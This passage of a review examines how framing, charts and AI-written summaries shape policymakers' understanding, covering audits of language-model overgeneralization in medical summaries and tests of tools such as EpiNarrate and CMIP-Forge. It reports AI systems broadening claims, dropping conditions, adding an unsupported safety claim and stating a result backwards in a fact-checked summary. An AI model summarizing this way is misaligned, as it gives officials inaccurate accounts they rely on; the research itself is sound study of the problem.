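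Suppose a minister will pay for a flood barrier if the chance of a damaging flood is at least 80%. The report calls the flood very likely, which the minister takes to mean about 70%. The minister doesn't build the barrier, even though the probability the report meant is high enough to justify it under the minister's own rule. Including the percentage would have prevented this and added only three or four characters, but such figures are the first thing people cut when they shorten a text. Budescu and colleagues tested the public, not ministers, but the disease problem gives little reason to expect that politicians would do much better.

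In *COP21 Climate Negotiators’ Responses to Climate Model Forecasts*, Bosetti, Weber and colleagues asked 217 policymakers at the 2015 Paris climate conference how likely various amounts of warming were by 2100. More than half were active negotiators, and eight led their countries' delegations. The policymakers then saw a chart of what the main climate models projected for one emissions path, and gave new probabilities for that path.

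Most of them moved towards the models, but not very far. About 19% adopted the projections almost exactly, 61% moved in their direction and 18% did not change their answers at all. On the whole, the new answers stayed closer to the policymakers' earlier beliefs than to the chart. A group of 140 business students began with similar beliefs and moved further. (Probabilities seem to have been unfamiliar territory for many of the policymakers. The four ranges of warming covered every possibility, but only 18% gave probabilities that added up to 100%, so Bosetti and colleagues rescaled the rest.)

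Bosetti and colleagues offer three explanations. Policymakers were more confident in their original answers than the students were. Negotiators may also have avoided answers that conflicted with their country's position. Finally, some people may not have accepted the emissions path as given, so their answers still reflected doubts about whether countries would follow it. That would be the opposite of the mistake with the virus, where readers forgot that a result was conditional. A summary can help with this third problem by repeating the condition next to the number, but it can't do much about a negotiating position.

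Bosetti and colleagues consider it rational for nearly anyone who isn't a climate scientist to adopt the models' projections. That standard is a little too strict, because the chart showed how far the models differed, and models can agree with each other and still be wrong. A policymaker who allowed for this would have given more probability to the extremes than the chart showed. But this allowance doesn't explain why the policymakers stayed so close to what they believed before seeing the chart.

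They also compared three versions of the chart. All three showed the average and a box containing the central 90% of projections. The second added dots for the models outside the box, and the third added a dot for every model. Policymakers who saw the third version were more likely to give answers close to the projections, except for warming above 4°C. Applied to the invented estimates of R, the third version would have shown the two clusters that the average concealed.

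The students' answers did not depend on the version, and only about 70 policymakers saw each version, so other researchers should repeat the experiment before anyone redesigns a report because of it. Still, the result suggests that extra detail can make a chart more convincing to its intended readers. A text summary usually removes that detail by reducing all the models to one range.

Charts can mislead as well. Fischer (2020), in *When IPCC graphs can foster or bias understanding*, studied this among decision-makers from governments and other organizations. According to Carbon Brief's *The perils of counter-intuitive design in IPCC graphics*, the study aimed to compare how well 110 decision-makers from 54 countries and 33 junior German diplomats understood the graphics with how well they thought they did. The article cites earlier research on public servants, which found that those who overestimated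 their understanding of climate change tended to support riskier policies, and that this overconfidence mattered more than their political views. A chart that confuses an official may therefore do less harm than one the official confidently misreads, because a confused official can ask for help.

### Which summaries politicians choose to read

A politician who never opens a brief won't see how its results are worded. *How Framing Steers What Politicians Pay Attention To*, a 2018 paper by Julie Sevenans, Stefaan Walgrave, Kirsten Van Camp and Peter Loewen, describes an experiment on what politicians choose to read. Politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel, including ministers and party leaders, saw short summaries of various issues and said how likely they would be to read the full information.

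Politicians were more interested in summaries that described conflict between parties, or between government and opposition, than in those that described other kinds of conflict. They were also more interested when a summary described politicians as responsible for a problem. Any mention of conflict increased interest among opposition politicians, while members of governing parties responded mainly to political conflict.

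This gives people who write the opening lines of a brief an incentive to lead with politics. "Ministers face criticism over hospital capacity" will probably get more readers than "The ensemble projects that admissions will exceed capacity", even though the second sentence contains the result. A writer, or an AI system that learns from which summaries people open, could gradually replace findings with politics without writing anything false. However, the experiment measured what politicians said they would read, and a busy minister may read whatever the private office puts first.

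### When ministers hear more than one version

In the disease problem, neither option is better on average, so a small influence can determine which one people choose. Real options usually differ in more than their wording. A minister with firm views about how much to spend per life saved, for example, will be harder to sway between partial measures and full closure. Weinberg also told the MPs to assume that no better proposal was available and that their choice had no consequences beyond those in the question, which a minister deciding on a lockdown cannot assume.

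Framing can also lead people to choose a clearly worse option. Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 people two choices at the same time. In the first, most took a certain gain of $240 over a 25% chance of winning $1,000. In the second, most took a 75% chance of losing $1,000 over a certain loss of $750. Together, the two popular choices give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two unpopular ones give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better whatever happens. The worse pair was chosen by 73% of people and the better pair by 3%. When another group saw the combined totals, everyone chose the better pair.

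Governments often make related decisions from separate briefs, such as one on closing schools and another on supporting parents who stay at home. Ministers could make the same kind of mistake if each brief is accurate but nobody adds up their consequences. A summary that combined the briefs would then do more to prevent the mistake than careful wording in either one.

Kuehnhanss and colleagues cite a study by Bütler and Maréchal that found equivalence framing effects in a real decision, a Swiss referendum. However, voters decide alone, while ministers have staff and argue with each other.

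James Druckman's *Political Preference Formation* (2004) showed some people one version of a problem and others both opposing versions. Seeing both greatly reduced the framing effect and often removed it. Discussion among people who had read different versions did the same, but discussion helped much less when everyone had read the same version. The participants were not ministers, but the result fits what one would expect in a cabinet meeting, where some members may have read about lives saved and others about lives lost.

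For discussion to counter the effects of framing, the ministers need to have read different texts. If every department gives its minister the same one-page summary, or uses the same language model to write its own, the cabinet resembles Druckman's groups in which everyone had seen the same version. Even a long meeting may not reveal that the summary could have been worded differently.

Opposing arguments also correct some kinds of framing better than others. If a brief says that 200 of 600 people will live, a sceptical colleague can work out that 400 will die. But if it leaves out the cost of a closure, the colleague has to find the number elsewhere, and nobody may have calculated it, as with the British circuit-breaker lockdown in 2020.

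## Audits of AI summaries of research papers

People wrote all the wordings in the framing experiments. To learn how language models word the same kind of material, researchers run audits, in which they collect many AI summaries and compare each with its source. Many audits use medical papers, partly because experts have already summarized so many of them.

### How an audit works

An auditor picks the sources by a fixed rule, such as taking the 25 latest articles in a journal, so that nobody can choose texts that are easy to distort. Each language model summarizes every source under the same instructions. Coders then apply one written rule to the sources and the summaries, ideally without knowing who or what wrote them, and the auditor counts the differences. Applying the same rule to summaries by human experts shows whether the AI system does worse than the people it might replace.

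The coding rule determines what counts as a distortion. The simplest rules measure only factual accuracy. In *SciZoom* (2026), a large collection of papers for testing AI summarizers, two raters checked 223 AI-written statements about what 50 papers had contributed. They found 91.7% fully supported and none unsupported, but did not measure coverage. Other rules look for changes in tone, as in Alessa and colleagues' work on altered sentiment. (Summaries made from numerical tables need a different method, because there is no original wording to compare.)

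*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, cites published rates of invented content from 1.47% to 61.6%. The rates probably differ in part because researchers counted different things.

Comparing a summary with its source also doesn't check the quality of the source. *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026) found that AI summaries quoted their sources accurately but sometimes repeated errors from poor ones. A faithful summary of a flawed epidemic model would likewise pass an audit and still mislead a minister.

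### Counting claims that grew broader

*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) was the first systematic audit of overgeneralization. It covers 4,900 summaries from ten language models. The models summarized 200 abstracts, half from medical journals such as *The Lancet* and half from general science journals such as *Nature*, and 100 full articles on clinical studies.

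Coders looked for three features in each text's claims about results. One was a generic, a statement about a whole category with no "many" or "60%" to limit it, such as "patients sleep better on the drug". Another was the present tense, such as "the drug improves sleep" instead of "the drug improved sleep". The third was a recommendation, such as "doctors should prescribe the drug". A text with at least one of these features had a "generalized" conclusion. If the summary had a generalized conclusion and the source did not, the coders counted it as an overgeneralization by the language model. Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the broader claim was true.

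One example concerns dulaglutide, a diabetes drug. The abstract concluded that weekly doses of 0.75 or 1.5 mg controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, without affecting their body mass index. The summary by LLaMA 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. It left out the dose, the period, the placebo and the lack of effect on body mass index, and added a claim about safety that was not in the original conclusion.

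The newer systems in the audit, which dated from early 2025 or before, summarized only the 100 medical abstracts out of the 200. The table shows how many of their summaries had a generalized conclusion under each of three instructions: a plain request for a summary, a request to work step by step, and a request to avoid inaccuracies.

| Text | Plain request | Step by step | Avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
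| Original abstracts | 20 | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | – | – |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | – | – |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |

The audit's best-known result is that the three worst systems overgeneralized in 26% to 73% of cases. These figures come from subtracting the 20 abstracts that were already broad from the number of broad summaries, so they understate how often the systems broadened a claim when they could. With the plain request, ChatGPT-4o broadened 48 of the other 80 abstracts (60%) and narrowed 3 of the 20 broad ones.

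Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, did best. None of the three versions tested differed significantly from the abstracts, and the oldest, Claude 2, had 19 generalized conclusions. However, Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced twice as many generalized conclusions as the abstracts and only one fewer than ChatGPT-4.5, which Peters and Chin-Yee count among the systems that overgeneralized. The two models are classified differently only because their results fell on either side of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

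Across the systems, the instruction "do not introduce any inaccuracies" nearly doubled the odds of a generalized conclusion compared with the plain request. DeepSeek went from 46 to 87, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 31 to 24. An official who adds such a line to a prompt may feel safer but get a worse summary. However, Peters and Chin-Yee tested only one wording, which doesn't mention doses, samples or time periods. An instruction to keep those details might work better.

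### The comparison with experts

Peters and Chin-Yee compared summaries of the 100 full articles by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek with summaries of the same articles from NEJM Journal Watch, a digest that medical experts write for doctors. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the AI summaries as in the expert summaries (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

The audit's abstract describes AI summaries as "nearly five times more likely" than the experts' to contain generalized conclusions, which is easy to misread because the underlying figure, 4.85, is a ratio of odds. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 20% of the experts' summaries had a generalized conclusion, the odds would be 0.25. Multiplying by 4.85 gives 1.21, which corresponds to 55% of summaries, or less than three times as many. The ratio is an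 average, and it differed widely between systems. The odds were about twice the experts' for one version of GPT-4 Turbo and 29 times the experts' for DeepSeek.

The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles. A writer can therefore shorten a clinical paper without broadening its claims, at least when writing for doctors.

### Objections to the count

Grawitch argues in *AI Overgeneralizes Science* that the audit measured changes in wording, not exaggeration. The audit's examples support this. One abstract reported that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more of a certain kind of extra heartbeat than avoiding caffeine. ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that coffee "does not significantly increase" these heartbeats. That change of tense counted as one overgeneralization, as did the summary that dropped nearly every condition from the dulaglutide trial.

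Grawitch also considers the baselines too narrow. An abstract is one of the most cautious parts of a paper, and scientists are expected to interpret their results more freely in the discussion section. Summaries for clinicians are a specialized genre. Readers often want a summary to explain what a finding means, so a summary may need to broaden the finding somewhat.

This objection is stronger for the abstracts than for the full articles, which have discussion sections and whose AI summaries still had 6.7 times the articles' odds of containing a generalized conclusion. Also, an official who asks only for a summary of a modelling report has not asked a language model to decide how far the results apply.

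The choice of material may matter more than Grawitch suggests. Of the 200 abstracts, 108 already had generalized conclusions, including 88 of the 100 from general science journals but only 20 of the 100 medical ones. With the plain request, GPT-4 Turbo raised the medical count from 20 to 50 and the general science count only from 88 to 91. GPT-3.5 Turbo left the general science count at 88. Almost the whole effect in these systems therefore came from medicine. However, the coding could not register further broadening once a source had one broad claim, so summaries of other sciences may still have been unfaithful.

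Fields also differ in how strongly researchers state their findings, so a rate measured on clinical trials may not apply to papers on climate or the economy. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) rated the strength of claims in several journals with a language model, and found the weakest in the humanities and social sciences and the strongest in formal sciences such as mathematics.

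The rule could also miss the omission of a scenario, which matters most in a summary of model runs. Suppose a report reads "Under fast immune escape, the ensemble projected 9,000 fewer deaths", and the summary reads "The ensemble projected 9,000 fewer deaths". The summary passes because it keeps the number and the past tense and makes no recommendation, but the minister can't tell from it that the result depends on a scenario.

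*CalBrief* (2026), a pilot test of AI briefings on scientific papers, takes the evidence into account when rating conclusions. A narrow conclusion doesn't lose marks if its wording stays within what the researchers measured and the evidence directly supports it. A conclusion counts as weak if its support is partial, indirect or contested. This is closer to what Grawitch wants but harder to apply, because coders have to judge the research as well as the grammar.

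### Does the result still hold?

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the 2025 audit, with the same coding, on systems released in 2026. Grawitch used the audit's three prompts to have ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5 summarize one article, the audit itself. The summaries did not reliably show the same kinds of broadening, though Grawitch notes that this evidence is only anecdotal.

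*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on newer systems. It compares human summaries with those of five language models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on material ranging from science news to European Union law. Raters who did not know the source of each summary preferred the human one in 66% to 90% of comparisons, depending on the system and material. On five-point scales, human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher for informativeness and faithfulness, but GPT and Claude scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher for coherence.

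An official who judges summaries by how well they read may therefore choose the less informative one. But Liu and colleagues didn't code for overgeneralization, and a summary can lose faithfulness points for many other reasons.

Their results on science news also show a problem with checking summaries only against the source. On that check, the human-written texts scored below the AI average. Their scores rose when the researchers also checked claims against outside knowledge, because the writers had added true background. A strict source check would also penalize an adviser for reminding a minister what happened in the last epidemic.

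Other comparisons find no gap between AI and human summaries. In *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts*, AI and expert summaries of a clinical consensus on knee rehabilitation received similar quality ratings. A consensus statement is easier to summarize than a trial because experts have already agreed on its conclusions. Quality ratings also may not reflect whether a summary omits a condition that limits a conclusion.

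The rates from 2025 are probably a poor guide to current systems. Overgeneralization may have become rarer, but the newer studies did not measure it. The audit also does not support claims about AI in general, because Claude and LLaMA gave such different results. A headline such as "AI exaggerates science" would count as an overgeneralization under Peters and Chin-Yee's rule. *Frontier Lag* (2026) estimates that 52.5% of abstracts of AI evaluations generalize from the language model tested to "AI" as a class.

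### Briefs written for policymakers

Doctors and ministers need different things from a summary. In *Sci2Pol*, Wu, Furnas and colleagues (2025) tested language models on policy briefs. They found 85 papers whose authors had also published a brief for policymakers, mostly in journals such as *Nature Energy* and *Nature Climate Change*. A standard brief has a short statement of the problem, about 150 words on findings, about 100 on methods, and a few implications for policy.

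Wu and colleagues gave 13 language models a range of tasks, including writing a whole brief from the full paper. Common automatic measures were unreliable for scoring the results. One, BERTScore, stayed high even when key sections were missing, because the remaining words still overlapped with the expert's text. The researchers instead had another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, score the texts for qualities such as completeness, accuracy and attention to the limits of the findings.

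Average scores for the writing tasks ranged from about 66 to 87 points. Gemini was not one of the 13 systems, so it never scored its own work. But two of Google's smaller Gemma models were included, and Gemini may have favoured a style it shared with them.

Experts who reviewed examples found missing content, invented claims, an unsuitable tone and vague recommendations. In one case, GPT-4o wrote a brief on carbon dioxide removal (taking the gas out of the atmosphere) and left out the figures for the scenarios. Without them, a brief can explain why removal matters but not how much each scenario requires, which a finance minister would want to know before funding it. Wu and colleagues chose this case to illustrate a type of failure, so it does not show how often AI-written briefs omit scenario figures.

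The two audits favour different systems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from the family that overgeneralized least, came eleventh of 13 on the policy writing tasks, while DeepSeek-V3 came second. The tasks and the versions of DeepSeek may have differed too much for a direct comparison, but the scoring rules also favour different kinds of summary. Wu and colleagues reward concrete implications that a policymaker can use, whereas Peters and Chin-Yee mark a summary down for making a recommendation if the source contains only descriptions. An office that relied on only one of these rankings could choose a system that leaves out what to do or one that goes beyond the evidence.

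The expert briefs are also an imperfect standard. Authors know their own papers best, but they want their findings to matter. The specialists who summarized their own projections of COVID-19 vaccination in the United States left out conditions too.

### How readers understand a general statement

Broad wording does less harm if readers mentally add the missing limits. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues tested whether they do in *Generics in science communication* (2026). They showed 192 laypeople and 240 people with postgraduate degrees one-sentence conclusions from psychology and medicine. Each conclusion appeared as a generic ("statins reduce the risk"), in the past tense, or with a hedge such as "the study suggests". Participants rated how widely it applied, on a five-point scale from only the people studied to all people. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 answered the same questions in 50 separate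 chats each.

Psychologists rated generics 0.32 points lower than laypeople did, and biomedical researchers rated them 0.48 points lower. ChatGPT-5 rated them 0.25 points higher than laypeople did, and DeepSeek rated them 0.53 points higher, about one point above the biomedical researchers. A biomedical researcher might write a generic with unstated limits in mind, and a language model might then pass it on as a broad claim to a reader who doesn't know the limits either.

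Experts from other fields did not differ significantly from laypeople, although only 39 of these experts took part. If that result holds, a minister with a doctorate in history would probably read "statins reduce the risk" much as the general public does.

Peters and colleagues also asked which wording best reports a statistically significant result of medium size. Of the human participants, 64% chose "this study suggests" and 6% chose the generic wording. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic wording in 52% of its answers. DeepSeek, like the human participants, mostly chose "this study suggests".

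One proposed remedy is to make AI systems report results in the past tense. On average, this lowered readers' ratings of how widely a finding applied by 0.36 points and made the finding seem slightly more credible. But laypeople still thought past-tense findings applied much more widely than the psychologists and biomedical researchers did. Saying who was studied would probably help more than changing the tense.

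### Possible causes

Peters and Chin-Yee changed the wording of the request and the temperature, one at a time, and compared the resulting summaries. Temperature controls how random the generated text is. At a temperature of 0, the odds of a generalized conclusion were 76% lower than at 0.7. Many chat services don't let users change this setting, but a government office that builds its own tool usually can.

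Other explanations are still mostly conjecture. Scientists and journalists often overgeneralize in papers and news stories, so a language model trained on such text could learn the habit. A proper test would train otherwise identical models on different texts and compare their summaries. In a related experiment, Wu and colleagues gave three language models further training on 639 pairs of papers and policy briefs. The models' average scores across all tasks rose by 2 to 8 points, so the choice of examples does affect performance, but the largest model's score for writing briefs fell from 84.8 to 81.5. The researchers did not count overgeneralizations.

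Training may also contribute to the broader summaries by rewarding confidence. Companies adjust their language models partly according to which answers human raters prefer, and raters may prefer a clear answer to a hedged one. Earlier studies cited by Peters and Chin-Yee found that this kind of training can make language models overconfident or less able to express uncertainty. Peters and Chin-Yee didn't vary the training in their own audit, so it can't show that such rewards caused the broader summaries.

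*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews several findings that fit this explanation. Ulmer and colleagues found that language models tend to favor decisiveness over expressing uncertainty. Harsha and colleagues found that models reported 94% confidence on average, whatever the quality of their explanations. Jackson and colleagues found that models were less likely to explain probabilities when a scenario was more severe or the user sounded anxious. If that also happens in summaries, a minister would get the least information about uncertainty during a crisis.

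One of the explanations ChatGPT-5 generated for choosing generics was that hedging can "dilute the message" for non-experts. A language model's explanation is itself generated text and may not describe what produced its choice, so this one may not support the idea that training rewards confidence.

The position of a caveat might also affect whether a summary includes it. Liu and colleagues found that AI summaries follow the order of the source more closely than human ones do, so a limitation on the last page may plausibly get less attention than a finding on the first. They compared finished summaries and did not test the effect of moving passages. A simple and useful test would be to move the same caveat from the end of a report to the beginning and count how often summaries include it in each position.

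### Whether the lost detail matters

An audit can show that a summary left out a detail, but not whether the detail would have changed anyone's decision. A doctor choosing a drug mainly to help a young patient lose weight would need to know that dulaglutide did not affect body mass, but a doctor concerned only with blood sugar might prescribe it either way. The omission counts as one overgeneralization in both cases.

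Research on medical summaries has mostly neglected the possible harm from errors, even though that harm is easier to define in medicine than in policy. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites a review of 30 studies, only one of which analysed the risks to patients from a summarizer's errors.

Auditors could better identify the errors that matter to policymakers by starting from a decision. Before anyone generates a summary, experts could list the facts that would change that decision, such as the cost of a school closure or the scenario behind a death toll. Coders would then check the summary for those facts and ignore harmless changes of tense. The list would still reflect what experts believe should change a minister's mind. To learn what does change it, researchers have to give readers different texts and ask them to choose a policy.

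## Tests of AI systems on real model output

A research paper contains written conclusions, but the output of an epidemic model contains only numbers. An AI system that summarizes this output therefore has to decide what the findings are before it can report them.

An ensemble of models can produce far too many numbers for a summary to report them all. Datta and colleagues describe a moderate ensemble with five scenarios, three outcomes, four population groups, 50 regions, 52 weeks and 23 points along each uncertainty distribution. They put the total at about 1.6 million entries, but these dimensions multiply to nearly 3.6 million. A brief with 30 figures would contain about one in every 120,000 of those entries. The entries also form more than six trillion pairs, and most comparisons between them would be meaningless, such as hospital admissions in Ohio in May against deaths in Texas in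 November. The order of the rows doesn't show which results matter, so following it doesn't help a language model choose what to report.

### How EpiNarrate turns a table into text

Datta and colleagues built EpiNarrate, which makes many of its decisions with fixed rules. They tested it on three rounds of the Scenario Modeling Hub's COVID-19 projections. In Round 19, for the 2025–26 season, scenario A had no vaccination campaign, and the other four scenarios combined two choices.

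| Vaccine recommended for | Campaign starts 15 August | Campaign starts 29 June |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk groups | B | C |
| Everyone eligible | D | E |

A language model reads the Hub's descriptions and identifies the two ways the scenarios vary, which Datta and colleagues call axes. It classifies whom to vaccinate as the policy itself and the start date as a detail of that policy. The result is a partial order, which ranks only some pairs of items. "High-risk groups, starting in June" comes below "high-risk groups" because it is a more specific version of the same policy. "High-risk groups" and "everyone" are different policies, so neither comes below the other.

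The system then takes every possible group of scenarios and calculates the lowest, highest and average of the medians in each group. Five scenarios form 31 groups, counting single scenarios.

The system compares two vaccination scenarios only if they differ in a single respect. It accepts B against D but rejects B against E, because nobody could tell whether the wider recommendation or the earlier start had caused the difference in results. Four of the six possible pairs meet this condition. The system can also compare A with a group of vaccination scenarios, or compare two groups that match in everything except the choice under study. These rules allow ten comparisons for round 19, each with results for several outcomes and age groups.

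For each state's results, the system calculates an expected figure based only on the general level of figures in that region and for that type of measure. It treats the actual figure as more surprising the further it is from the expected one. Vermont stood out, for example, because vaccinating high-risk groups there would avert about 74 hospital admissions per 100,000 people. The system limits how many of its top findings can concern the same measure, because the list might otherwise repeat one pattern for state after state.

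The language model, Google's Gemma 4, writes the text last. Before writing each bullet point in the national summary, it must list the comparisons it is using, copy their values, show any arithmetic and confirm that every number in the sentence appears in these notes. The system removes the notes from the finished summary but saves them as a log, so an official could trace a number back to the table.

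Surprise was only a rough guide to what readers need. Experts rated the 15 most surprising state findings and would have kept only five. Some of the rejected sentences didn't mention the vaccination policy behind the figure, or called a number higher than expected without giving the expected number. A minister could not have used those sentences even if the underlying pattern was important.

### Accuracy and coverage in three rounds

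Datta and colleagues compared EpiNarrate with several simpler methods, including giving the data directly to OpenAI's language model GPT-5.5 and asking for a summary. They scored the summaries from 0 to 1 on the factual accuracy of their numerical claims and on their coverage of the findings in the Hub's expert reports.

| Round | EpiNarrate: accuracy | EpiNarrate: coverage | GPT-5.5: accuracy | GPT-5.5: coverage |
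|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 100% of 26 claims | 0.62 | 100% of 15 claims | 0.28 |
| 18 | 89% of 34 claims | 0.44 | 88% of 28 claims | 0.40 |
| 19 | 100% of 30 claims | 0.78 | 100% of 13 claims | 0.35 |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 were given the data in the same way, and accuracy alone gave no reason to prefer either in round 19. GPT-5.5 was cautious and made few claims, but it missed several of the experts' main findings. Claude Opus 4.6 was less accurate than GPT-5.5 in rounds 17 and 18, and in round 19 it described the COVID-19 projections as an influenza study.

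The coverage scores depend on very few findings. The experts' report for round 19 yielded seven. EpiNarrate covered four fully and three partly, and a partly covered finding counts as half, so it scored 5.5 out of 7. If GPT-5.5 was tested on the same seven, its score of 0.35 equals about 2.5 findings, and the large gap in the table is about three findings. In round 18 the two systems scored almost the same.

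Datta and colleagues also tested EpiNarrate with parts removed. Removing the notes before each bullet point increased the number of claims in the summary from 30 to 46, but only 70% were accurate. Removing the partial order left the claims correct but reduced coverage from 0.78 to 0.28. This is direct evidence that a summary can omit most of what experts consider important and still pass a fact-check.

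### False statements in a summary that scored 100%

The round 19 summary with the perfect accuracy score contains a statement that is almost certainly false. According to the summary, deaths would rise by 2.6% if the campaign switched from vaccinating high-risk groups in August to vaccinating everyone in June. But according to the next bullet point, the wider recommendation reduces deaths by 2.2% to 2.8% and the earlier start reduces them by 2.0% to 2.6%, so making both changes should reduce deaths by more than either one alone.

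The 2.6% probably comes from a correct comparison that the language model described backwards. According to the summary, vaccinating everyone reduces deaths by 18.7% compared with no campaign, and vaccinating high-risk groups reduces them by 16.6%. For every 100 deaths without a campaign, that leaves 81.3 and 83.4, so deaths would rise by 2.6% if the government narrowed the recommendation from everyone to high-risk groups.

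According to another sentence, the August start "alone" reduces deaths by 16.7%. Changing the start date makes a difference of only 2% or 3%, so nearly all of that reduction comes from vaccinating people at all. The 16.7% comes from comparing a mixture of scenarios B and D with no vaccination campaign. Datta and colleagues explain that their rules forbid mixing the two policies this way, but their published list of comparisons includes such a mixture.

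Even the correct "2.2% to 2.8%" could mislead, because it looks like an uncertainty range but gives the results for the two start dates. EpiNarrate calculates these differences from medians, so the width of the uncertainty ranges doesn't affect them.

The accuracy check missed all this because it mainly tested whether the numbers had a source. A language model looked for each number in the table of comparisons, EpiNarrate's own log or the experts' key points, so a correctly copied number could pass even if the sentence around it was wrong. The check did catch some misleading wording in another summary, which reported that deaths fell by "6.6% to 8.4%" although one of the three values behind this range was a slight increase.

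Several features of the test may also have favoured EpiNarrate. GPT-5.5 received only a random sample of the table, with three of the 23 points on each uncertainty distribution, while EpiNarrate's programs could use all of it. The results therefore can't separate the benefit of good rules from that of complete data. The comparison would have been fairer if GPT-5.5 could have run its own calculations on the full table. EpiNarrate also used expert reports from other rounds as a guide to style, and it may have picked up what experts usually report. Datta and colleagues state that all their language model calls used Gemma 4, so the same model apparently both wrote and scored EpiNarrate's summaries.

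Three rounds from one project are a small sample, and the expert reports include only some of what is in the same tables. The test is still the best available for this kind of summary because it measured omissions as well as false statements.

### Explaining a tax calculation

In an economic version of this design, the language model does none of the arithmetic. PolicyEngine is a free tool that applies tax and benefit rules to households and calculates what a reform would do. The same inputs always produce the same numbers, and a language model only explains them. Society in Silico's *AI Enters the Picture*, the developer's own account, describes how this works.

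In March 2023 PolicyEngine began generating prompts for users to paste into ChatGPT. Each prompt listed the rules a reform would change and their current values, gave the reform's effects on the budget, poverty and the distribution of income, and included guidance on style. In one example, ChatGPT wrote that a reform would raise the maximum tax credit for workers without children from $560 to $1,502 and cut revenue by $10.4 billion. Researchers reviewed and edited the drafts.

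This arrangement protects well against invented numbers, but whoever writes the prompt still influences the emphasis. Society in Silico gives the example of a reform that reduces poverty by 3% and costs $50 billion, and leaves it to people to judge whether that is worthwhile. A text that opens with the poverty figure makes a different case from one that opens with the cost. If the poverty rate was 10% before the reform, the writer could also describe the reduction as a fall to 9.7%, which sounds much smaller.

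PolicyEngine's explanation of a marginal tax rate, the share of an extra dollar of income that a household loses, involves a similar choice. In one example, the rate is 67%. Income and payroll taxes account for about 36 percentage points, and tax credits that shrink as income rises account for the other 31. A minister who reads only "67% tax rate" might want to cut taxes, while one who reads about the credits might want to withdraw them more slowly.

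PolicyEngine publishes its prompts, so critics can at least examine the instructions used to generate the text. They can also check how the calculation treats changes in behaviour. Estimates of how people would respond to a reform depend on economic research and choices about method. An explanation that omits those choices could make a result that depends on them look like simple arithmetic.

PolicyEngine later tried giving language models more of the work. Three AI agents, which are language models that plan steps and use software, fetched the data, wrote the analysis and formatted the report. They matched human work on standard analyses but had trouble with interactions between British benefits, such as Universal Credit and Housing Benefit. They also needed exact instructions, such as to report winners and losers by constituency, so a report might omit the losers if an official didn't ask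 about them.

The account gives no accuracy or coverage scores for the explanations, and a developer has an interest in presenting its own design favourably. Digital Government Hub's *PolicyEngine at Policy2Code Demo Day at BenCon 2024* confirms that the team demonstrated an AI explanation feature that year, but a demonstration is not a test. PolicyEngine lists 10 Downing Street and the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee among its users, but they may use only the calculations and not read the AI-written text.

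### When the language model does the calculation

*Trusting your LLM* (Dotter and Shao, 2026), a study from the US policy research organization Mathematica, tested whether language models could do the calculations themselves. It used 35 questions about data from the American Community Survey, which covers the US population. Many answers required survey weights. If a survey reaches only half as many renters as it should, for example, each renter's answers have to count twice.

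Nigenda, Dotter and Burns (2026) report that the language models answered 75% to 92% of the descriptive questions correctly when they could open the data and run code. Results varied more on questions about cause and effect. ChatGPT 5.1 answered all of those correctly but made mistakes on population estimates, so officials can't assume that a system that handles a harder-sounding task will also handle an easier one.

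These error rates add up in a brief with many figures. If each figure had a 92% chance of being right and the errors were independent, all the figures in a ten-figure brief would be right only 43% of the time. At 75%, that falls to 6%. Current systems may well do better, because language models have improved since the test. Poor labels and documentation also lowered accuracy across the systems Mathematica tested, and a government office can fix those without waiting for a better language model.

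Without access to the data, the language models often made errors large enough to change a decision-maker's conclusion. The researchers tested them this way mainly to check whether they had memorized the answers. *Climate Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar weakness, with errors of 3–6°C when language models gave typical local temperatures from memory. The models reproduced roughly how much the world had warmed since the third quarter of the twentieth century, but not the pattern of where it had warmed most. A chatbot without access to climate data is therefore a poor source for a mayor who wants to know how one city's climate has changed.

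Mathematica's test measured only whether the language models answered given questions correctly. The models did not have to decide which of the 35 answers a minister should see.

### Climate model output

Systems that work on climate models combine several of these tasks. In *CMIP-Forge* (Pantiukhin, Shapkin and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent searches the scientific literature, downloads climate model output, chooses which models to trust, writes the analysis code and describes the results. The developers present seven cases and are unusually open about what went wrong.

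One case concerned rainfall in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, in a scenario with very high emissions. The agent kept three of the ten models it had evaluated. On average they projected 39% more rain by the end of the century, but individual results ranged from a decrease of 0.02 millimetres a day to an increase of 0.56. Pantiukhin and colleagues rightly consider the average misleading without this range. Their statement that the models disagree on whether the Sahel will become wetter or drier also needs the numbers, because the lowest result is barely below zero and closer to no change than to a serious drought. A minister planning irrigation would need to know that the projections range from almost no change to a large increase.

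For its report on Mediterranean summers, the agent selected three models, which projected average warming of 5.55°C for Spain and Portugal and 5.98°C for Greece and Turkey. A summary could accurately report that Greece and Turkey had the higher average without mentioning that the models differed from one another by about 2°C on that region alone, far more than the 0.4°C between the regions. The agent included this caveat, but the user had explicitly told it to. Whether it would have done so otherwise is unknown. Running the same request with and without the instruction would be an easy test.

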